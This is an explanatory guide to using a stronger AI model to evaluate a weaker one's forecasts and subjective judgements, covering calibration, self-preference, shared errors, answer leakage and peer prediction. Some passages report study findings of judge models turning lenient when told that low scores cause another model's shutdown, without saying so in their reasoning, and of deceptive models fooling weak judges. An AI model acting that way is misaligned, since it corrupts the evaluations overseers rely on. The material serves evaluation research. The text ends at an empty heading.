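# Using a stronger AI to evaluate a weaker AI on forecasts and subjective questions

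## The evaluation task and its basic terms

Developers often use one AI model to grade the answers of another, a practice known as "AI-as-a-judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). In one narrower use, a more capable model evaluates a less capable model's judgement by measuring how well it forecasts events and answers questions that call for an assessment rather than a fact.

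Suppose a foundation relies on a cheap model for everyday advice and wants to know how good the model's judgement is. It writes 1,000 questions and puts them all to the cheap model and to a much stronger one. The foundation can already look up the answers to 300 of them, and another 400 are about events in the coming year. The last 300 are assessments that no event will settle, such as how much value a certain charity has created. The foundation can therefore check 300 of the cheap model's answers today and 700 in a year, but it has the stronger model's answers to all 1,000 on the first day. The problem is to work out how much those answers reveal about the cheap model's judgement.

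The *evaluator* is the stronger model, which questions, compares and scores. The *candidate* is the weaker model being tested. A *verdict* is the evaluator's rating, preference or right/wrong decision on one answer. The *protocol* is the fixed procedure: the questions, the prompts (the instructions that each model receives), the order of steps, the scoring and the method for combining verdicts into a result. If the protocol changes, the score can change even when the candidate has not. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), describes an application whose coherence score rises from 90 to 92 percent in a month. The application may have improved, or a coworker may have corrected a typo in the judge's prompt and made the judge more lenient.

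### Three kinds of question

An *already resolved* question asks about something the foundation can look up, for example whether the European Central Bank cut its main interest rate at a meeting last spring. A good answer puts a high probability on what happened. Grading is quick and needs no evaluator, but a model whose training data included the outcome can recall it instead of forecasting it. Old news articles given to a model can also reveal the outcome, because some of them contain later edits. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) mentions a research team that avoided this by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which left its system without access to most of the web. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) relied on already resolved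 questions. If the people running the evaluation know the answer and the models do not, they can use the question as an *anchor question* to check both models.

The question of whether US inflation will exceed 3 percent next June *resolves later*, when the outcome is known. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, since an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. If a candidate gives a probability of 60 percent to each of a set of independent events whose true chance is 70 percent, its error is 10 points. Among 20 such events, the share that happens will typically differ from 70 percent by about the same amount, which can hide the error. Among 400, the share will typically differ by only about 2 points, so the error can be detected. The foundation therefore needs hundreds of questions. Until the outcomes arrive, the best standard it has for judging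 a forecast is the probability that a better forecaster would give. A score computed against the evaluator's probability is a *proxy score*.

A *subjective* question, such as "How much value has this charity created in the past five years?", calls for a judgement and never resolves. An answer might count as good if it is close to the estimate a panel of experts would reach after months of study, or if its reasons hold up under criticism. Either standard needs a human or machine judge, and an answer can meet one standard but not the other.

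Some questions that look like forecasts never resolve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. If they win, that question will resolve. But the person asking probably wants to know whether electing Democrats harms the economy, and a slump in 2027 wouldn't settle this, because a bad economy in 2026 could have caused both the victory and the slump. Settling it would require a second world in which the Democrats lost. Researchers can partly substitute for that world with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that they can reload from a saved position with exactly one thing changed.

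For questions that do resolve, good judgement has two parts. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the events a model puts at 70 percent should occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A model that answers "40 percent" every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so it is of no use to anyone choosing between options. A second model says 90 percent for 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 30 percent for the other 50, of which 5 happen. It separates the two groups well, but its probabilities are 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from every answer would correct its calibration, while no such simple correction would help the first model. The charity question has no frequency to compare with, unless the foundation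 asks something slightly different, such as how probable it is that an expert panel would put the value above ten million dollars, and then convenes the panel.

### Stronger and trusted

The evaluator has to be stronger than the candidate and it has to be trusted. A model can be one without the other.

*Stronger* means more accurate on the questions being asked. A high rank on general benchmarks does not guarantee this. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so a famous general model could be the weaker AI on a set of election forecasts.

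Accuracy matters because an evaluator without an answer key has little else to go on. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that such a judge must in effect solve the question itself and then check whether the candidate agrees. If so, its verdicts can be no better informed than its own attempt. The hypothesis covers tasks with a single right answer and no rubric or outside evidence. It therefore fits a factual question better than an essay on a charity's impact, where a judge may catch a contradiction without its own estimate of the impact. The hypothesis is consistent with a result in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), where bigger models were generally more accurate both at answering questions and at judging answers.

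A judge that cannot solve the questions can badly misestimate the share of correct answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), language models graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells, of which only 20.4 percent were correct. Working without reference answers, the small model Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 41.1 percent of the right ones. Because most of the answers were wrong, it accepted far more wrong answers than it rejected right ones. It therefore marked 0.204 × 0.589 + 0.796 × 0.457, or about 48 percent, of all answers correct, more than double the true share. The still smaller Qwen3-8B marked 62 percent correct. Another judge, which also saw only the question and the answer, accepted 11.1 percent of the wrong answers and marked 23 percent of all answers correct. The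 answers came from six models pooled together, so these figures do not describe a stronger judge evaluating one weaker candidate.

*Trusted* means that the evaluator has no reason to mis-score and that its users know it behaves consistently. One possible reason to mis-score is that the evaluator is related to the model it scores, or is the same model. Huyen cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 favoured its own answers with a 10 percent higher win rate, and Claude-v1 with a 25 percent higher one. An evaluator may also mis-score because of what it is told about the consequences of its scores. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three judge models rate the same 1,520 responses, mostly for safety, while varying one sentence in the instructions. The sentence said that low scores would lead to the scored model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or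 that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. Judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of a set of borderline-harmful answers that one judge flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1 percent to 23.3 percent when the instructions mentioned the release. That judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, but a keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences.

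The effect persisted in the largest of the three judges, DeepSeek-V3, which flagged 5 to 7 points fewer of the borderline answers under each of the three sentences. All three judges are older models, and none was grading forecasts, so the size of the effect may differ in the foundation's case. Either way, the foundation can easily avoid the effect by not telling the evaluator what depends on its verdicts.

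A judge can be inconsistent without any motive. Huyen points out that the same judge with the same instructions can give different scores on two runs. Averaging over repeated runs removes much of this variation, but the effects of context are harder to average out. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that judges changed their rating of an identical answer when they saw surrounding material from other agents, with some raising the rating and others lowering it. If a team swapped one evaluator for another, a candidate's score could therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the candidate.

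A small model may deserve trust as an evaluator, even if it is no stronger than the candidate, if a team has measured its error rates for years. A stronger model that scores related models too leniently does not deserve trust.

### Why use an AI evaluator at all

The outcomes of forecasts can arrive too late to help someone choose between two models now. On ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, a new system must wait 50 days before it enters the main ranking, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). A provisional ranking is available after about ten days, but it covers only questions that software generates from data series such as share prices, not those drawn from prediction markets. For horizons beyond a year, Forethought expects there to be no ground truth for training forecasting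 systems.

Human experts could do the evaluation instead, but they are expensive. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks per problem. Most organisations could not do this for 1,000 questions and several candidates. Subjective questions have no outcome to wait for, so either a person or a machine has to judge the answers.

Even if a stronger model is available, the foundation might keep using the weaker one for the reasons Huyen gives, which are cost and speed. For example, a company may have a cheap in-house model write every response and pay for the best commercial model to evaluate one percent of them.

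Using a stronger AI to evaluate a weaker one has become more plausible because the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Good and mediocre AI forecasters evidently differ a great deal in skill, so an evaluator drawn from the good ones would have differences to detect. But both comparisons measured how well AI systems forecast, and a system that forecasts well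 may not be good at grading other forecasters.

### The better-studied opposite problem

Most research on judging across a gap in ability studies the reverse case, in which a weak judge evaluates a stronger model, because it is motivated by *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. They compared debate, in which two stronger models argue before the judge, with consultancy, in which one model tries to persuade a judge that can ask questions.

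The difficulty there is that the model being judged can outwit the judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They propose instead to score an answer by how much it helps a third model predict what other models will answer. A weak judge can also misjudge an honest model that works in an unfamiliar way. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compared records of models solving tasks to predict how those models would do on harder ones. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared a few months later.

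The main attraction of using a stronger model to judge a weaker one, rather than the reverse, is that a stronger evaluator should be harder to fool. For the same reason, findings about one arrangement do not transfer directly to the other. Huyen observes that this method cannot evaluate the strongest model, because no stronger model exists to judge it.

### A minimal protocol

The foundation could proceed as follows.

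1. Check the evaluator. Put anchor questions to both models and confirm that the evaluator is the more accurate, then repeat and reword some questions to see whether its verdicts hold still. There is no shortcut past this: according to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), every question about the judge itself requires known answers or varied phrasings.
2. Choose and write the questions, in all three kinds, and fix the prompts and the scoring before the candidate answers anything. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the questions that give the expected result.
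3. Collect answers from the two models separately, so that neither copies the other, and ask for probabilities wherever the question allows them.
4. Score the forecasts against outcomes where outcomes exist, and by proxy score where they do not. Keep the two totals apart, because the proxy score inherits the evaluator's mistakes.
5. Have the evaluator judge the subjective answers against written criteria, without knowing which model wrote them.
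6. If the budget allows, let the evaluator question the candidate, or let the two exchange reasons and revise their answers (*deliberation*). Save the original answers, since a revised one may owe more to the evaluator than to the candidate. A bare protocol can leave this step out.
7. Compare a portion of the verdicts with *trusted labels*, meaning verdicts from outcomes, experts or a costlier process, and correct the totals for the errors that turn up. Repetition averages out *random error*, which scatters in both directions. It does nothing about *systematic error*, which leans the same way however many verdicts the foundation collects.
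8. Send a random sample of questions to a costlier judge, or keep it for a better model to judge some years from now. For the charity question, this is the nearest thing to an outcome that the foundation will get.

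## Checking that the evaluator is stronger and can be trusted

The foundation can start with its 300 resolved questions. They can serve as anchor questions if they all resolved after both models' training data ends and neither model can look up the outcomes. Both models answer them under the same conditions, and the foundation compares the models' accuracy.

The foundation should compare the evaluator and the candidate within each domain as well as overall, because a model can be better on average and still worse on public health. But each domain has fewer questions, so chance affects the comparison more. Suppose the evaluator answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and the candidate 70 percent. On 20 percent of the questions only the evaluator is right, and on 10 percent only the candidate is. Over 300 questions, chance typically moves the 10-point lead by about 3 points, so the lead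 is unlikely to be luck. If the foundation splits the questions into six domains of 50, chance typically moves the lead by almost 8 points, and an evaluator with a true 10-point lead would show no lead in about one domain in eight. With about 120 questions per domain, the lead would be twice as large as its typical chance variation. The foundation may have to merge domains or write more anchor questions for the ones it cares about most.

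A higher rank on general benchmarks cannot replace this check. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models on 208 questions from a prediction market, using the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.284, a gap small enough to be chance. Both models had only their training data to go on, and both did worse than answering "50 percent" every time, which scores 0.25. In a spring 2026 comparison by Metaculus, which gave every model the same prompt and news search, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.32 points and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62. Their uncertainty ranges overlapped even after nearly 300 questions. The models in each pair are closely related, and a much wider gap in benchmark rank would be better evidence, but the benchmarks would still measure performance on other tasks.

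The software around a model also affects how well it forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the top five bots in one tournament beat a plain version of their underlying model by 5 to 11 points per question, which is about as much as models improve in nine months. A candidate with good search tools could therefore out-forecast a stronger model without them. The evaluator has to pass the check with the tools and prompts it will use in the real evaluation.

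### How well current models forecast

The professionals' narrow win on Metaculus in summer 2026 was the latest result in a series of such contests. The score is a difference in accuracy, with zero meaning that the teams did equally well and a negative number meaning that the professionals won. Wilson gives the full series:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
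| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring gap could also easily have been due to chance. But both figures are for a team of bots, and the foundation will probably use a single evaluator. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, four of the ten professionals outranked every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

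Models without specialised forecasting software were further behind. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* used a scale that sets the old model GPT-4o at zero. The professionals scored 36, the combined forecast of the site's users scored about 22, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 19.5. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated in July 2026 that the best specialised systems would score around 31.

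ForecastBench gives AI a slightly better result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. On questions that software generates from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the provisional table. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the reliance on human predictions from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* also notes that the original superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters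 have only 57 resolved market questions, which count for as much in their overall score as their 521 data-series questions. These results suggest that the top AI systems and superforecasters are roughly equal, but their exact order is uncertain.

An AI that matches strong forecasters on one set of questions may not match them on another. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but fell slightly behind market prices on 1,610 harder questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") than on ordinary ones. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in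 mathematics, that year. A foundation mostly asks what will happen if it funds something, so an evaluator that has done well on election questions still needs to be tested on conditional anchor questions.

### Planted answers and reworded questions

The foundation can test how well the evaluator judges answers, separately from how well it answers questions itself, by having it compare answers of known quality. For each of 100 anchor questions, the foundation prepares a good and a bad answer and asks the evaluator which is better, without revealing how the answers were made. An evaluator that guessed would nearly always get between 40 and 60 right. The two answers should be of similar length and appear in random order, because length and order can influence a judge's choice.

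Qiu and colleagues produced such pairs by running the same model twice, telling one copy to answer honestly and the other to deceive. Because both answers come from one model, a difference in ability cannot explain why a judge prefers one of them. Some of the bad answers should be as subtle as the candidate's real mistakes. If every planted error is obvious, the evaluator will pass easily and the foundation will learn little about how the evaluator handles the real answers.

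The next check is to reword the questions and see whether the answers are consistent. If the evaluator puts the chance that inflation will exceed 3 percent at 40 percent, and the chance that it will be 3 percent or lower at 75 percent, at least one answer is wrong. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models given the same news articles forecast less accurately when the prompt framed the task as a story.

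For verdicts, the foundation can paraphrase the instructions and count how many verdicts flip. Some will flip even with the same instructions. If the evaluator reaches its usual verdict on a given answer 90 percent of the time, two independent runs will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, of the answers. The foundation therefore has to compare the flip rate after paraphrasing with the rate between two runs of the original wording to tell whether the new wording has an effect. An evaluator whose verdicts never flip may still be wrong every time, so this check cannot replace the anchor questions.

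### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. Many judges also favour models from their own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that they favour models that merely behave like them. The candidate's score may therefore be too high if it is a smaller model from the evaluator's developer, or too low if the evaluator compares the candidate's answers with its own.

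Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better than other models' answers. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score the judge gives its own answer. Suppose the judge gives its own answers 8.1 out of 10 on average and their average gold score is 7.4. The difference is 0.7, but some of it may arise because the judge scores every model's answers too high. If it scores other models' answers 0.5 too high, only 0.2 is self-preference.

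A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from an equally able model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. The foundation can make the same comparison if its planted answers include wrong answers from the evaluator's model family and from unrelated models of similar ability.

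One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with judges that scored answers against written criteria. It measured self-preference with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour their own answers. When only the most predictable answers were compared, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation for code. Self-preference was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the coding benchmark. Removing the author's name from an answer may therefore not be enough, because the judge may recognise the style. Choosing an evaluator from a different developer is a simpler precaution.

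### Shared errors

An evaluator with no favouritism can still overrate a model that makes the same mistakes. Suppose the evaluator answers 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly, the candidate answers 60 percent correctly, and the evaluator marks the candidate's answer correct whenever it matches its own. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 48 percent of the questions and give the same wrong answer on about 3 percent. The candidate's measured accuracy will be about 51 percent, below its true accuracy of 60 percent.

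If the candidate also fails every question the evaluator fails, and picks the same wrong option on 87 percent of them, the two agree on the 60 percent of questions the candidate gets right and on another 17 percent where both are wrong. The candidate's measured accuracy is then 77 percent. An unrelated candidate with a true accuracy of 65 percent and independent errors would score 54 percent, so the evaluator would rank the worse candidate first.

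*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Such overlap also weakens panels of judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured agreement on errors in much larger collections of models, including one of 349. More accurate models shared more errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Using a stronger evaluator therefore does not prevent shared errors, and they may be more common with a fairly good candidate than with a poor one.

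Knowing who developed each model helps only partly. In the same study, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so the foundation should check the errors directly by counting how often both models give the same wrong answer to the anchor questions they both get wrong. With three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The expected rate is higher if one wrong option is especially tempting.

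This check requires many questions that both models get wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude model on 46 difficult science questions, and both were wrong on only 12, too few for a statistically significant result. Both models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, so an evaluator that confidently agrees with the candidate may still be wrong.

Forecasts need a different check because two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70 percent chance will both look wrong if it doesn't happen, even though neither made a mistake. The foundation can instead compare each model's probabilities with a trusted reference, such as a market price that neither model saw, and see whether the two models tend to err in the same direction. They may often do so, since *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research showing that forecasts from leading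 models can be highly correlated.

### Peer prediction when the checks leave doubt

If the foundation cannot establish that its evaluator is stronger or honest, it can use the version of *peer prediction* that Qiu and colleagues propose as an alternative to ordinary judging.

1. Several models answer the same question separately.
2. Another model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer.
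3. The second model earns log Pr(other's answer given this answer) − log Pr(other's answer).
4. The procedure repeats for every pair of models, and with every predictor if there are several. Each model's score is the average of what it earned.

The predictor doesn't have to know the right answer. Suppose the question is whether a charity's bed nets reduced malaria in a district. Models that examine the evidence agree 80 percent of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance. An honest model answers "yes", and the predictor raises its probability of a "yes" from the other model from 50 to 80 percent. The honest model scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the other model answers "yes", and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, if it answers "no". Its average score is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19.

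A model that always reports the opposite of what it concludes averages −0.64, and one that gives no information scores zero. A single question is weak evidence because the honest model loses points on one question in five. Over 100 questions, chance moves its average by only about 0.06.

This calculation assumes that the predictor knows the 80 percent figure and that the models believe it too. In general, the method assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all the models and predictors start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers. Under this assumption, no model can gain by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of this result without it, but that version needs many models and predictors from the same population, so one evaluator and one candidate are not enough.

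The method also rewards models for reporting what they believe, so they earn points for honestly repeating a misconception they all share. It can also reward deception if enough of the models are deceptive. In one experiment with four copies of a model, a predictor with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) rewarded deception once at least two copies were deceptive.

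The main argument for peer prediction is the finding that ordinary AI judges failed against much larger deceptive models. Those judges had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and they faced models that the researchers had told to deceive. The finding gives no reason to expect the same failure when the judge is the larger model. A separate experiment by the same researchers suggests the opposite. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions, and the researchers measured how closely each method's scores tracked correctness:

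| Size of judge or predictor (parameters) | Ordinary judge, correlation with correctness | Peer prediction, correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 500 million | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 billion | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| 7 billion | 0.24 | −0.16 |

The ordinary judge did better than peer prediction when it had 1 billion parameters or more. At 7 billion, when the judge was larger than three of the four models, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. If the foundation's evaluator has passed its checks, replacing its verdicts with peer prediction could make the results worse. But the experiment doesn't show that a larger judge is safe from deception, because it measured correctness and all of the models are tiny by current standards.

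If the evaluator has not passed, the foundation should choose a small predictor. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on questions with known answers and keeping the one that does best. The reliability of peer prediction also varies by subject. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A question about how much value a charity has created probably has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics, so peer prediction is least proven on the questions where the foundation has no other way to check the answers.

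## Choosing and writing the questions

The number of anchor questions the foundation needs depends on how precisely it wants to know the evaluator's error rate. If the evaluator gets 4 of 100 anchors wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. If it gets 16 of 400 wrong, the range is about 2.5 to 6.5 percent. The size of the rest of the set does not affect these ranges, so an evaluation with 10,000 questions needs no more anchors than one with 1,000. The foundation's 300 anchors are enough for two domains of 120 questions, with some left over.

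Anchors with outcomes can't show how well the evaluator handles subjective questions. The foundation could pay an expert panel to answer 50 of its 300 subjective questions in advance and use those as anchors too.

### Topics, time horizons and base rates

The questions should resemble the ones the foundation will later put to the candidate. Public question sets often cover a different mix of topics. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that 3,353 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions were about security and defence, nearly all of them from a single database of armed conflicts. Questions from the betting site Polymarket lean towards sport and cryptocurrency prices. A high score on either set would be of little use to a funder of health charities.

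Questions that resolve within weeks are the easiest to collect, but a model that does well on them may do badly on questions about the next three years. The foundation should include some long-range questions, even though it will have to score them by proxy at first.

A question set also needs both likely and unlikely events, and evaluators should report the scores for each group separately. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 events that each have a 50 percent chance and 50 rare events that each have a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates (how often events of each kind happen) gets an average Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125 overall. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the others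 scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although a foundation worried about rare disasters would want the first.

### Events that decide many questions

Ten questions about how many patients clinics will treat in ten countries may all depend on whether the US Congress cuts foreign aid. If a set of *n* questions has *m* questions per event, and the scores on two questions about the same event have a correlation of ρ, the set is worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, 400 questions about 40 events are worth 400/3.7, or about 108. If the 400 questions covered 200 events instead, they would be worth about 308.

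The correlation varies a lot between kinds of question. Guang Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school maths problems, many of which were variants of the same template. The model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when every problem had its own template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The correlation between coding tasks from the same software project was much lower, at about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only about as informative as 26 chosen at random. Qiu did not study forecasts, so the foundation would have to estimate the correlation from its own resolved questions.

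An event that affects many questions can also reward overconfidence. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip decides whether every event in a set has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin answers "50 percent" each time. Its average log score (the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so closer to zero is better) is −0.69. A gambler who always answers "two thirds" averages −0.64 if the chance is two thirds and −0.87 if it is one third. For a second gambler who always answers "one third", these scores are reversed. Each gambler does worse than the honest forecaster on average over many such sets, but in any one large set, one of them almost certainly does better.

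It is unclear whether current models gamble like this on purpose. Even if they don't, an overconfident model that happened to guess right about the aid budget could come first if the foundation compares many candidates. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and varying the date on which the models forecast, so that no single event affects every test.

### How answers leak

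*Leakage* occurs when a model gets information about an outcome that a real forecaster could not have had. The choice of questions alone can cause it. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model in 2025 could infer that the answer is no from the fact that the question has already resolved, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of leakage in at least 3.8 percent of one published question set and 10 percent of another. The foundation can avoid it by using a resolved question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

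Questions written from news reports after the event can also reveal their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model can guess that the answer is yes. After training on such questions, a small language model from 2021 correctly answered over 80 percent of new yes/no questions from the set without being given any news to read.

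Training data can also include outcomes from after the developer's stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a November visit. Questions about outcomes from at least a few months after the stated cutoff would probably avoid this problem, and questions about outcomes from after the model's release are safer still.

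The foundation can also test for recall directly by asking about an outcome without giving any background. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a model given only the date said there was about a 97 percent chance that Amazon's capital spending had risen in the third quarter of 2020. Spending had risen, and the model could have answered "unknown", so its confidence suggests that it recalled the outcome.

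### When only the evaluator knows the outcome

A stronger model is often newer, so the evaluator's training data may include outcomes that are missing from the candidate's. The evaluator could then pass the anchor check using memorized answers, yet forecast no better than the candidate on the 400 open questions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found a case of this. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. Only DeepSeek's training data covered those months. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. A foundation that used the late-2024 questions as anchors would have concluded that DeepSeek was a much stronger forecaster than GPT-5.1, when it was no better and perhaps slightly worse.

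Telling models to ignore outcomes they may have seen is not enough. Models normally do much better on questions whose outcomes they could have seen. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only what was known before 2023, but this removed just 48 percent of that advantage. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed that they were still using later information, because over 98 percent of the reasoning contained no reference to later events.

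Newer models may be better at ignoring an outcome, at least when they learn it from the prompt. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 how everyday situations had turned out and asked them to ignore this. On average, the models rated those outcomes no more likely than before. But an outcome stated in the prompt may be easier to ignore than one learned in training.

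An evaluator that knows the outcome may also judge the candidate unfairly. If it knows a clinic closed, it may mark down a forecast that gave a 30 percent chance of closure, even if 30 percent was the best estimate at the time. The foundation should therefore drop any anchor that resolved before the newer model was released. Because new models appear every few months, most of the remaining anchors will be about short-term events.

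### Search results and copied forecasts

If the models can search the web, limiting the results by date does not reliably keep out the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages relevant to 393 resolved questions, using a date filter meant to exclude anything published after each question opened. At least one page gave away the answer for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo.

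Some pages had changed since publication. For example, a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and an article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 revealed an answer by not mentioning a war.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages. When it read the pages with major leaks instead, its score improved to 0.108.

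A search engine can leak information about later events even when every page it returns was written before them, because its ranking can reflect what people cared about afterward. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Filtering pages by their content reduces leaks but doesn't catch them all. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter and found that 1.37 percent still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If these results turned up at random, a model that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one leaked fact, though that fact might not be relevant to the question. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that keeping leakage low without losing accuracy required both filtered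 search and a check on the date of each claim in the model's reasoning. However, *AIA Forecaster* reports that removing the forecasts with suspected leaks made no material difference to its ForecastBench score. Giving both models the same saved collection of pages from before the outcome is safer than relying on filters.

A model can also copy human forecasts. People have been betting on some public questions for years, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market price as the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions. A candidate that finds the price could match the evaluator without any judgement of its own. The foundation can write questions that no market covers. Or, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, it can show every model the price and measure how much each improves on it.

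### Generating questions automatically

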